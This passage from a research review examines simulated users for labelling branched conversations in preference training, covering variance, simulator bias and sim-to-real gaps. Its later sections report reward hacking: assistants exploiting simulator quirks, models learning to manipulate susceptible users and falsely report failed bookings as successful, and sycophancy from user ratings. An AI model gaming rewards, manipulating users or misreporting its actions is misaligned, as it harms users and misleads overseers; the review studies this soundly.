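The closest experiment is by Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. They changed one token in a model's answer and had the same model rewrite the rest, using either the original random draws or new ones. Across 4,000 rewritten answers for each of two models, reusing the original draws kept the text closer to the first version than new draws did. In one example, they renamed the heroine of a story from Lyra to Maeve. The next sentence stayed the same, but the plots then diverged. One story ends in regret and the other in a happy reunion, so a judge scoring the endings would have found little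 in common.

That change was a single word, whereas a clarifying question and a complete letter hardly overlap. Even a small chance of divergence at each token adds up. If two texts that had matched so far had a 97% chance of agreeing on the next token, about half of all pairs would have diverged by the 23rd token.

De Mijolla and colleagues tested shared noise on pairs of reworded questions. It raised the similarity of the two answers from 71 to 80 out of 100 for a Llama-3 base model, but only from 86 to 87 for the version trained to follow instructions, the kind used for role-playing simulators. The figures of 80 and 87 come from a variant that ties the noise to tokens instead of positions, which helps when the same phrase appears a few words later in one text than in the other.

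A developer can test whether shared noise reduces the spread of score differences between branches by running ten pairs of continuations with shared noise and ten without for each of a few dozen prefixes, then comparing the spreads within each prefix. A correlation between the branches' scores across all prefixes would be misleading, because an easy task raises both scores whether or not the noise is shared.

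Less noisy comparisons are useful only if they also improve training. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) tested this with an office agent whose tools failed at random. The agent attempted each task eight times, and training reinforced the attempts that did better than the others. In one version, all eight attempts faced the same failures. At the start of training, the failures accounted for 33–38% of the variance in rewards, so sharing them reduces the variance of the difference between two attempts' rewards by about a third.

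After training, the agents with shared failures succeeded in 66.8% of test tasks and the others in 61.8%. The agents with shared failures did better in all three pairs of runs, by 4, 1 and 10 points. But the study's registered main criterion was based on the whole learning curve, and the results didn't meet it because one of the three pairs showed no gain on that measure. In a second experiment, where the grader made random mistakes instead, sharing them made no clear difference. The results favour sharing, but three pairs of runs with one small model are not conclusive.

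Sakib also constructs a case where sharing makes reward differences 9% less variable but more than doubles the variance of the training update. The grader's mistake affects either all eight attempts or none, so one update in ten vanishes instead of many shrinking a little. This can't happen with two branches and a squared loss like REFUEL's, because the replies are fixed before the continuations start and the update depends on the scores only through their difference. Reducing the variance of that difference therefore also reduces the variance of the update.

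Coupling can reduce the judging needed as well as the sampling. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares successive versions of a model. For each prompt, the original version generates a reply, and each newer version copies it word for word as often as its own probabilities allow. Identical replies have identical scores, which cancel in the difference, so the judge doesn't need to read them. For two small models, this removed 56% and 90% of the scoring calls that remained after removing duplicates. In comparisons made during a training run, the complete method cost 46–51% less than independent sampling at the same precision.

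Two branches always contain different candidate turns, so a judge who reads whole transcripts never gets identical inputs. The saving could apply only if the score depends on the end product alone. For instance, if both branches produce the same program, we know the difference is zero without running the tests.

### Fixed rules and deliberately unusual replies

Sharing random draws between the branches does not change either branch's average score, whereas other ways of controlling the user change that average and therefore the quantity the developer wants to estimate.

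One way to give both branches the same user is to have the user follow strict rules. *Hear2Act*, a benchmark by Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), tests whether voice assistants react to a user's tone. Each simulated user has three unstated needs, ranked by importance. If the assistant asks about a specific attribute, the user reveals the matching need. If it asks an open question, such as whether anything else matters, the user reveals only the most important need that the current suggestion fails to meet. A language model only puts the answer into words. Because the rules never vary, Liu and colleagues can attribute differences in outcome to the assistant.

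That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a label should reflect a turn's value with real users. If 70% of real users would answer turn A's question and the rule makes every simulated user answer it, turn A's estimated value rises from 7.8 to 9, and its lead over turn B grows from 1.4 to 2.6. The rule makes the scores vary less but shifts their average away from the correct value. Lowering the simulator's temperature risks the same error and can make the simulator easier to exploit.

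A second approach looks for unusual users. DIVERT, the error-finding method in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, uses a language model to pick the user message that would most change the agent's behaviour if replaced. DIVERT then generates three alternatives and keeps the one least similar to the original. The replacements stay plausible, and in one check 25% of them strayed from the user's intent, compared with 28% of the simulator's ordinary messages.

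However, it can reverse the label when used to estimate branch value. Suppose the original reply in each branch is the common one, and the three alternatives come from the usual distribution. After turn A, at least one alternative is "just guess" 66% of the time, although only 30% of users say it. This lowers turn A's estimated value to 6.4. After turn B, at least one alternative is the rarer reply 49% of the time. That reply leads to a score of 8, which raises turn B's estimated value to 7.0. A developer who knows how common each reply is can avoid this reversal by running a continuation for each reply and weighting its score by the reply's frequency.

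### A user who already knows the ending

Developers often take the description of a simulated user from a recorded conversation, because it makes the user realistic. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Controllable User Simulation* that this can cause a problem they call look-ahead bias. A language model reads the whole recording and summarizes the user, for example as "a frustrated user booking a flight", and the simulator then plays that user with a new assistant. But the user may have become frustrated only because the old assistant was unhelpful. In that case, the simulator will complain even if the new assistant does everything right, because the description contains the effects of replies that the new assistant never gave.

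In their simplest example, a shop assistant recommends one of two items. Customers buy the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half the recordings carry the label "made a purchase". A simulator given a recording's label reproduces the labeled outcome. If a new assistant always recommends the first item, its true success rate is 80%, but the simulation still gives 50%.

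They also derive the size of the error. Let $\tau$ be a conversation, $z$ the label, $h_{t-1}$ the transcript before turn $t$, $u_t$ the user's message and $a_t$ the assistant's reply. The simulation produces the conversation too often or too rarely by the factor

$$\frac{P_{\text{sim}}(\tau)}{P(\tau)}=\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\prod_t\frac{P_{\text{old}}(z\mid h_{t-1},u_t)}{P_{\text{old}}(z\mid h_{t-1},u_t,a_t)}\right],$$

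where $P_{\text{old}}$ refers to conversations with the old assistant, and the average is over the labels that an annotator might give $\tau$. Each fraction is 1 if the assistant's reply says nothing about the label. For a successful recommendation of the better item, the factor is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

In a branched comparison, this bias can hide the difference the developer wants to measure. If the recorded user ended up satisfied and the description says so, the simulator will lean towards satisfaction in both branches. If the old assistant had asked about work experience, the description may say that the user talks about the bookshop, and the simulated user may then volunteer it after turn B. Using the same description in both branches or running more continuations would not fix this.

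Tennenholtz and colleagues measured such distortions on WildChat. Real conversations averaged 4.3 turns, compared with 7.4 for simulators trained with summaries of the whole conversation and 8.6 for a model prompted with the summary. Adding a length limit lowered the prompted model's average to 4.5, but 38% of its simulated users then made highly detailed requests, versus 11.5% of real users.

One remedy is to describe only what was true before the conversation began. Another is to have the simulator update the user's mood and intent at every turn, using only what both sides have written so far. A simulator trained the second way averaged 4.8 turns and wrote messages of nearly human length. But about 21% of its users still made highly detailed requests. It also left 77% of tasks unresolved, while the simulator trained with summaries left 83%, closer to the human rate of 85%.

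The benefit was clearer with unfamiliar assistants. In conversations about buying shoes with a very terse assistant, real users wrote about 12 words per message. The simulator trained with summaries wrote 25, one with turn-by-turn updates wrote 14, and one that also received the assistant's instructions wrote 12.

For branched conversations, the description can safely include anything the user had decided or revealed by the end of the prefix, since both branches share that past, but nothing later. This allows the documents that Wu and colleagues use as goals, which existed before the conversation started, but rules out a summary of how a recorded user reacted to the next reply.

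## How simulated users differ from real ones, and which branches that favours

Every method so far, from running more continuations to sharing random draws, brings an estimate closer to a branch's value with simulated users, but the developer needs its value with real users. The difference between the two is the simulator bias. It can make a branch that clearly wins in simulation lose with real users.

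### An error that extra continuations leave untouched

Let $b_A$ be the simulator bias of turn A, which is its value with the simulator minus its value with real users, and let $b_B$ be the same for turn B. $\Delta$ is now the gap between the two turns with real users, and $\hat D$ is the average score difference over $n$ independent continuations of each branch. The expected squared error of the estimate is

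$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat D-\Delta)^2\big]=(b_A-b_B)^2+\frac{2s^2}{n}.$$

The first term is the squared bias of the gap and the second is the variance due to chance. Only the second contains $n$.

In the earlier example, where the simulator overrated the worse of two turns by 0.15, the squared bias is 0.0225. With a standard deviation of 0.30 and one continuation per branch, the variance is 0.18, so chance adds more error than bias does. With eight continuations per branch, bias and chance contribute equally, and with 49, bias makes up 86% of the squared error. Going from one continuation to 49 reduces the typical error from 0.45 to 0.16, but it cannot fall below 0.15. Adding more continuations therefore makes the developer more certain that the worse turn is better.

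Bias that raises both branches' scores equally does no harm, because it cancels in the difference. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how much cancels in a simpler setting, with six language models answering 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries. The six models had 58% of the variance in their errors in common. About two thirds of that shared part was the same in every country, so it cancelled in comparisons between countries. But the average error fell only from 20 percentage points to 17, because the difference still contains the remaining errors from both countries. The same arithmetic applies to branches, though the percentages won't carry over because survey answers aren't dialogues.

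### When a question drives users away

In the cover letter example, turn A's question is worth 7.8 points and turn B's generic letter 6.4 when 70% of users answer the question. A simulated user who always answers widens A's lead from 1.4 points to 2.6, but some real users would close the window instead. Suppose a conversation that ends without a letter scores 0, and 70% of the users who stay still answer. If a share $q$ of users leaves after the question, turn A is worth $7.8(1-q)$, which drops below 6.4 once $q$ exceeds 18%. If 25% leave, A is worth 5.85 and B is better by 0.55 points, but A still leads by 2.6 in the simulation. The widely used simulator prompt described earlier lets the simulated user end the conversation when the goal is met or out of reach, which doesn't cover leaving because of a polite question.

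Turn B could win even if users left both branches equally often, because someone who leaves after turn B at least has a generic letter. If that letter is worth 4, B wins once more than 26% of users leave.

An over-helpful simulator can also favour the branch that doesn't ask a question. After the generic letter, a simulated user might mention the museum job and the bookshop without being asked. Turn B would then score 8 every time, and A's lead in the simulation would be 1 point, less than its true lead of 1.4 with users who stay. A developer who knows only that a simulator is too cooperative therefore can't tell which branch it favours.

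### 451 people and 31 simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with human ones on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They recruited 451 people to play the customers, gave them the same instructions as the simulator, and had them talk to the same agent, GPT-5.2. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks and rated the agent afterwards. Then 31 language models played the same customers.

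Zhou and colleagues compared behaviour on four dimensions, using word lists and text patterns. The table gives some of the largest differences.

| Dimension | Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of at most three words | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Messages with a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information | Identifiers, such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
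| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

Zhou and colleagues scored each comparison from 0 to 100 by dividing twice the smaller number by the sum of the two and multiplying by 100. The politeness figures, for example, give 2 × 15.3 / 64.3 = 0.48, or a score of 48. Their overall index averages the scores for the four dimensions with two others, which measure how closely the agent's success rates match those with people and how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while groups of participants compared with each other scored 92.7.

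The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that such simulators create an "easy mode". In one pair of transcripts, a participant returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode when asked for identification, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, confirmed the order and the refund method in one message, and finished in three turns.

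The study has limits. Its participants were acting out someone else's problem. An automatic filter removed conversations in which they had not made a reasonable effort, and this may also have removed some realistic impatience. The figures for reactions to errors cover all messages, including ones that didn't follow an error.

Asking the simulator to act more human did not fix the problem. For 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and emotional language became rarer. The overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

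### Which replies benefit

Simulated users that are easier to help than real ones change preference labels only if they favour some replies over others. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) gives an example, in which the same simulator worked through the same tasks with assistants that reported results differently. The simulator completed 62.8% of the workflows correctly with an assistant that said only whether an attempt had succeeded, and 92.8% with one that repeated the details of each attempt.

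The reason was the simulator's memory. In one task, the simulated user had to try five car models in turn. The user gave up after three when the assistant didn't repeat the name of the model just tried, but reached the fourth and succeeded when it did. Most people can probably keep track of five cars, so if two branches differed in this way, much of the 30-point gap would come from help that the simulator needs and people don't. Giving the simulator a record of its own attempts made the assistant's style matter much less.

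Replies that contain a mistake may benefit too. In one of Zhou and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation. The human customer repeatedly objected that it was wrong. The simulated customer apologized, admitted not knowing which reservation was right, and asked the agent to add three bags to the one it had found. A simulated user like that will make the branch from a confidently wrong candidate turn look smoother than it would be with a real user.

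### Predictable users and false precision

A simulator with too little variety also distorts the developer's estimate of the chance error. In the drop-out example, the simulated user always answers the question, so turn A scores 9 in every continuation, while turn B scores 6 or 8. Turn A wins every comparison, and the sample-size formula (adapted for unequal spreads) gives a sample size of one continuation per branch. With real users, a quarter of whom leave, turn A scores 0, 5 or 9, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Turn B is then better by 0.55 points on average, but establishing this with 5% label error would take about 130 conversations per branch.

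In Zerhoudi's data too, the spread of a simulator's answers is a poor guide to its accuracy. An estimate of a difference between countries counts as wrong here if it is off by more than ten percentage points. For five of the six models, a wrong estimate had a larger spread than an acceptable one only 51–58% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Disagreement between models was a better guide, identifying the wrong estimate 75–80% of the time.

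A developer could therefore run each branch with several simulators and ask people about the pairs on which the simulators disagree. The gain may be modest, though. Among estimates with a clear verdict, the share that were wrong fell from 64% to 55% when Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement. Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all the models share.

### Learning from what real users wrote

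If prompted assistants make poor users, an obvious remedy is to train a model on real users' messages, as Naous, Laban and colleagues did with UserLM and the WildChat conversations. Zhou and colleagues included its 8-billion-parameter version in their comparison, where it scored 62.0, well below the prompted GPT-4o-mini's 72.1. It sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM than with people, which Zhou and colleagues put down to its trouble following complex instructions, not to realism. General chats with an assistant seem to be poor preparation for playing a customer with a detailed brief. (Suh and colleagues judge simulators by testing the resulting assistants on people, which a later section describes.)

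In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) first trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to simulate users, using up to 160,000 sessions with Ash, a mental health support chatbot. They then trained a second model, a discriminator, to estimate after each user message whether the session is real. They picked the two messages that most clearly revealed a session as simulated, sampled eight alternatives to each, and used DPO to steer the simulator towards the most convincing alternative. After three rounds of this, team members shown a real and a simulated session side by side identified the real one 55% of the time, down from 67% before the first round.

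Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the simulator predicts how often a chatbot goes wrong, for instance by being unempathetic. Across 14 chatbots, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.53 for the simulator trained only on real sessions, 0.63 for the prompted Llama model, and 0.82 after two rounds of adversarial training. With so few chatbots, these estimates are uncertain, and the plausible range for the highest is about 0.5 to 0.94.

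Zhu and colleagues' replication of a live experiment bears more directly on preference labels, because it concerns differences between chatbot versions. The company had changed three chatbots to try to reduce issues, and compared the old and new versions by testing both on real users. The replication used the simulator from before the adversarial rounds.

| Chatbot | Change in issue rate, simulated users | Change in issue rate, real users |
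|---|---|---|
| A | +0.60 points | +0.85 points |
| B | +0.45 points | +0.32 points |
| C | +0.35 points | −0.12 points |

All three increases were statistically significant in the simulation, but only the first was with real users. Zhu and colleagues describe the directions as consistent, but chatbot C's issue rate fell in live use, though by an amount that chance could easily explain. The simulated results correctly indicated that the change had failed overall, but with more certainty than the live data justified.

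Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, also reward a simulator for passing as human, but one message at a time. A judge model is given a user's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one generated, and rates from 1 to 7 which is more likely to be real. They capped the reward at a rating of 5 because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write messages that the judge rated more human than the real ones.

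People then took the same test. In chats with an assistant, they picked the generated message over the real one 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator trained only to imitate. On Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 41%. A rate above 50% means participants found the simulated message more convincing than the real one, so the test measures what people expect a user to sound like, not whether the user would have answered the question, complained or left.

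### Learning what users decide

*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator to reproduce real customers' decisions. The data come from customer-service conversations on a mobile app, where a merchant wants the customer to leave contact details but many customers drop out. Before each message, the simulator writes a reason and a score for how willing the customer currently is. It first learns to imitate real conversations. It then practises with a fixed assistant and earns rewards for ending at the same level of willingness as the real customer and for getting there by a similar path.

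In the test conversations, 51.2% of real customers left their details, compared with 50.5% of those simulated by TRACER. With prompted models, the rate ranged from 5.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 79.7% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, so general assistants aren't always too compliant when they simulate customers. TRACER also predicted 79% of individual outcomes correctly, while the prompted models predicted at most 59%. Guessing would give about 50%.

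Training TRACER by imitation alone, without its reinforcement learning stage, made its text much more convincing but its decisions less accurate. Annotators could tell the prompted general models from real customers more than 98% of the time, but they identified the real customer only 62% of the time when the alternative was the imitation-only version. However, only 12% of that version's simulated customers left their details, which was further from the real rate than the 37% for the prompted model it started from.

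Chen and colleagues also had seven assistants talk to TRACER and to human role-players. The two rankings of the assistants by conversion rate were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.955. In a second test, three annotators judged whether a customer's willingness should fall, stay the same or rise after a single assistant message. TRACER matched their judgment in 89% of the cases where they expected a fall, 74% where they expected no change and 81% where they expected a rise. This test comes close to measuring how a user would react to one reply or another, but it compares the simulator with annotators' expectations and not with what customers did.

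### Simulators that rate the assistant and simulators that train it

A developer also needs a score for each branch, and automatic scores can differ from users' judgments. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations that τ-bench's rules had marked as failures. Naous and colleagues train simulators to generate a private thought about the assistant's last reply and a satisfaction score from 1 to 5 before writing each message. WildChat users left no such ratings, so Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer them from the conversations.

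*SimulatorArena* (2025) compares simulated users with real ones and includes human scores of the assistant. On 909 of its conversations, the ratings had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with those scores, depending on model size, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models. The advantage came mostly from document writing. In mathematics tutoring, the largest prompted model did slightly better. With a correlation of 0.4, a rating is still weak evidence about any one conversation, and two branches from the same prefix often differ less than two unrelated conversations do.

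The ratings worked about as well as a separate judge when used as a training reward, and they cut the amount of computing by more than half. The resulting assistants met 41.4% of the requirements in a test scored by Gemini, compared with 41.1% for assistants trained with the same simulator and a separate judge. The untrained assistant met 28.8%.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in combining these ideas. It trains a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations, then on a dataset in which users explained why they wrote each message. The final stage trains the simulator on several tasks, one of which rewards it for displaying 13 difficult habits of real users at natural moments. These habits include keeping criteria hidden, changing the requirements along the way and refusing to clarify. On a benchmark that compares whole simulated conversations with human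 ones, the simulator scored 94.0, against 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. The biggest improvements were in how users share information and pace the conversation.

Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds in 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with people and in 82–84% when leading models play the user. With the purpose-built simulators, its success rate was within about 10 points of the human figure. But 63.6% is also the rate that Zhou and colleagues found for an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that number, part of the gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent, rather than from simulated users being easier to work with.

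Phan and colleagues then trained agents by reinforcement learning, with either MIMESIS or GPT-5.5 as the user, and tested them in eight environments with nine other simulators. The agents trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5. Adding written coaching based on the simulated user's private thoughts raised the average to 31.1. The benefits of training with MIMESIS therefore carried over to other simulated users, but it is unknown whether they carry over to people, since the test included none. The nine simulators also share habits, so their agreement is weaker evidence than nine independent checks would be. Agents can also learn to exploit these habits, as the next section describes.

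### From human-like text to human-like rankings

Most of this evidence shows that simulated conversations resemble human ones, but that doesn't show that the right branch wins. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the usual quality measures detect a bad simulator by introducing ten faults, such as approving broken work, changing the user's goal or favouring one particular agent. Sets of measures adapted from three earlier studies detected six, five and six of the ten. All three sets missed the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranking. Their combined scores were also higher for simulators that approved broken work than for normal ones.

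A new set of measures by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues detected all ten faults. When the measures were applied to six simulators and 351 real sessions, no simulator was best overall. The simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that stayed closest to real users' behaviour, so a developer who picks a simulator for its realism may not get the best labels.

There is some evidence that simulators can rank as people do, but it comes from comparing whole assistants, as in the tests of TRACER and DIAL. Assistants differ in every message they write, and those differences add up over a conversation. Two candidate turns after the same prefix may differ by much less, so a simulator bias too small to change the ranking of seven assistants could still reverse many preference labels.

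Two projects come closer by checking how a simulator responds to a change in the assistant. *ConvApparel* (2026) tests whether simulated shoppers, like human ones, become more frustrated and critical with a bad assistant. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) replays recorded coding sessions in which the user objected to an agent's action, once with an agent that repeats the action and once with one that avoids it. With a good simulator, the second agent should be more successful. But each recording contains the real user's response only to the action they objected to.

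None of these studies tests whether real users' outcomes after two replies to the same prefix differ by as much as the simulation predicts. A company with a deployed assistant could run this test without sending anyone back to an earlier message. At some point in each live conversation, it would simulate the branches following two possible replies, then send half of the users the reply that did better in simulation and the other half the reply that did worse. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.40 across conversations, then with 300 users in each group, the difference between the groups' averages would have a standard error of about 0.03, small enough to detect an average advantage of 0.10.

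## When the assistant learns to exploit the simulator

A biased simulator mislabels some pairs even if the assistant never changes. Training makes the problem worse because it moves the assistant towards the replies that score best, including those the simulator overrates. Suppose the simulated job seeker tends to accept any letter followed by "This is ready to send". After training on thousands of branches, the assistant may add that sentence to every letter, good or bad. This is called simulator exploitation, where the assistant learns behaviour that raises its score only because of biases peculiar to the simulator.

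### Other reasons why a gain disappears

A trained assistant can also lose its advantage outside the simulation for more ordinary reasons. It may have learned to raise the judge's score, for example by asking many questions when the judge rewards questions for their own sake, as CollabLLM's does. It may have overfitted to the training goals, so it writes good letters to museums but not to hospitals. Or it may have learned a real skill that helps only with some users, such as summarizing a user's long answers, which doesn't help when someone types three words.

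A developer can narrow down the cause by changing one part of the training set-up at a time and checking whether the gain survives.

| Cause of the gain | New goals | Different judge | Different simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator exploitation | Survives | Mostly survives | Disappears |
| Pleasing the judge | Survives | Disappears | Mostly survives |
| Overfitting to the training goals | Disappears | Survives | Mostly survives |
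| A skill that suits only some users | Survives | Survives | Shrinks or disappears |

Branching can help separate exploitation from a narrow skill, which these tests don't do. The developer deletes the suspicious sentence from a reply and runs continuations of both versions. If the sentence raises the score with the training simulator but doesn't improve the letters, it has only stopped the simulated user from objecting.

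*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) uses a different probe. A model is trained to find profitable plans under written regulations, and a second model simulates the results. The trained model could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. Liu, Mou and colleagues take this as evidence that it had learned loopholes in the rules rather than which plans the simulator favors. The probe can miss exploitation, though, because a model may learn to produce plans that the simulator scores highly without being able to predict those scores.

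If the simulated user also rates the assistant, as in the work of Naous and colleagues, pleasing the judge is almost the same as exploiting the simulator.

### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting exploitation runs as follows:

1. The simulator has regular habits.
2. Some candidate turns trigger them.
3. The score rises when they do.
4. Training makes those turns more likely.
5. Real users lack the habits, so the gain disappears with them.

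Plenty of evidence shows that simulated users have these habits. The simulated customers that Zhou and colleagues studied, for example, volunteer details and stay cooperative when the agent makes mistakes.

Fewer studies show that particular replies trigger such habits. In one, the simulated car buyer from the previous section completed far more workflows when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that prompted simulators accept wrong answers and reveal correct ones too early.

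Whether the score then rises depends on how the developer computes it. A judge that reads the transcript may give credit for a contented closing message. A program that checks the final result won't, but it can still reward a leaked solution. Wang and colleagues put the correct solution in the simulator's prompt, so an assistant that gets the simulator to reveal it can get a perfect score without solving the problem.

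The fourth premise follows almost directly from how training works. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) presents a toy model in which the reward depends on a hidden quality of each action and ignores a second trait. The second trait spreads if it tends to occur with the quality and becomes rarer if it tends to occur without it. A phrase that tends to occur with high simulated scores should spread in the same way.

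The claim about real users has the least support. Nobody seems to have isolated a trick that a policy learned from a simulated user and then tested it on people. Many such tricks would probably fail, given the measured differences between simulated and real users, but some may work because people also accept confident wrong answers.

### Training with one user and testing with another

Spoken-dialogue researchers encountered this problem when simulated users were still small statistical models. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) trained dialogue systems with several such models and tested them with others. The learned strategies depended heavily on the user model, and a strategy trained with a poor model could do well when tested with that model but fail with a more sophisticated one. Schatzmann and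 colleagues therefore doubted the common practice of training and testing with one user model, and proposed a way to compare strategies using recorded dialogues with people.

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest modern experiment. It trains customer-service agents that read and change a database while DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the customer. The agent gains points when the database becomes more like the correct final state, compared row by row, and loses points when it breaks a company rule. No judge reads the conversation, so the agent can't gain by pleasing one. But it can gain from what the simulated customer tells it, for instance by phrasing questions so that the customer gives extra hints.

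To study exploitation, Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice from the same starting point, once with the simulator at a temperature of 0.1 and once at 1.0. During training, they tested both versions on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and again with GPT-4.1.

Training reward rose faster and stayed higher for the agent trained with the low-temperature simulator. In tests, this agent kept its high scores to the end when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, it improved and then got worse, and its score on retail tasks fell sharply after peaking around step 600 to 700. The agent trained with the simulator at a temperature of 1.0 earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or kept rising, and it eventually overtook the low-temperature agent.

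This example suggests why a simulator is easier to exploit at a low temperature. Suppose one wording of a question gets a helpful answer 60% of the time at a temperature of 1.0 and another wording 40%, and that the first token of the answer determines whether it is helpful. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, so the first wording succeeds about 98% of the time and the second about 2%. The first wording's advantage grows from 20 percentage points to almost 97, so training reinforces it much faster.

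The agent's score with GPT-4.1 fell after its peak, which is the strongest sign of exploitation. If the agent had only learned skills that don't transfer, the score should have levelled off instead. But the score may also have fallen because the agent forgot how to handle replies that the predictable customer never gave, and Zeng and colleagues show no transcript of a learned trick. The higher training reward is weak evidence by itself, because a predictable customer may be easier to serve.

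The comparison rests on two training runs and includes no people. GPT-4.1 is another language model, so a habit it shares with DeepSeek-V3.2 would not show up as a drop. Training used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the results may not carry over to DPO.

### Learning to manipulate the user

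In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models, including Llama-3-8B, to earn good ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and travel booking. The models learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement and to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

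In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, and the model learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. An average score over all users would hardly reveal this. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using a judge model to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

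This is a borderline case of simulator exploitation, because real people can be susceptible too. Ratings from real users carry a similar risk. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* names a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely contributor. Replacing the simulator with people would therefore remove tricks that work only on language models, but not manipulation that also works on people.

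### One round of DPO or many

No published study seems to test whether DPO on branched conversations leads to simulator exploitation, so what follows is mostly reasoning. In a single offline round, the developer samples all the candidate turns before training starts, and the labels can reward only quirks that already appear among them. The toy model in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* has the same limit, since a trait that no action displays can neither spread nor decline.

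Suppose the assistant writes "This is ready to send" in one reply out of 1,000. With four candidates for each of 2,500 prefixes, the sentence appears at about ten prefixes. Ten pairs out of 2,500 are unlikely to change the policy much, even if the reply containing the sentence wins every time.

If the developer samples new candidates after each round, the sentence can spread. Suppose each round triples the odds that a reply contains it. The share of replies with the sentence then grows from 0.1% to 0.3% after one round, 2.6% after three and 20% after five. By then, 58% of prefixes have at least one candidate that contains the sentence, and two rounds later the assistant uses it in more than two thirds of its replies.

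More continuations per branch would speed this up, because labels with less chance error favour the trick more consistently.

Even a single round carries some risk. A language model generalizes, so pairs that favour mildly reassuring replies may teach it to write far more reassuring ones than any in the data. The DPO loss also depends only on how the probability of the chosen reply changes relative to that of the rejected one, so both can become less likely while replies that nobody sampled or scored become more likely. The parameter $\beta$ limits this drift, but Zeng and colleagues set the corresponding penalty to zero in their main training runs.

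Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained Gemma-3-4B to edit documents and solve math problems in conversation, and repeated each experiment three times. They trained one version with CollabLLM's offline DPO and two others with reinforcement learning, in which the assistant keeps generating new conversations with the simulator. The table gives means and standard deviations.

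| Training | Documents (BLEU) | Thousands of tokens per document conversation | Mathematics (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 2.47 ± 0.12 | 82.3 ± 0.6 |
| Offline DPO | 33.1 ± 0.4 | 2.38 ± 0.07 | 82.3 ± 1.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, prompted simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 4.00 ± 0.07 | 89.3 ± 3.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, calibrated simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 2.27 ± 0.08 | 91.5 ± 1.3 |

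Offline DPO had little effect. Reinforcement learning with the prompted simulator improved the mathematics, but it made the documents worse than the untrained model's and the conversations much longer. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to policies that exploit a permissive simulator. The two methods differ in their learning algorithm as well as in repeated sampling, so comparing them can't show that repeated sampling caused the damage.

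Williams and colleagues come closer to testing repeated DPO. They trained in rounds with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from replies marked good or bad, and sampled new conversations from the updated model each time. Their results suggest that DPO-like methods offer no special protection against exploitation once training is repeated. Baruch and colleagues ran seven rounds of DPO itself, and scores rose. But they tested with the same simulator and judge they had used for training, so the higher scores could reflect either real improvement or exploitation.

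### More varied users

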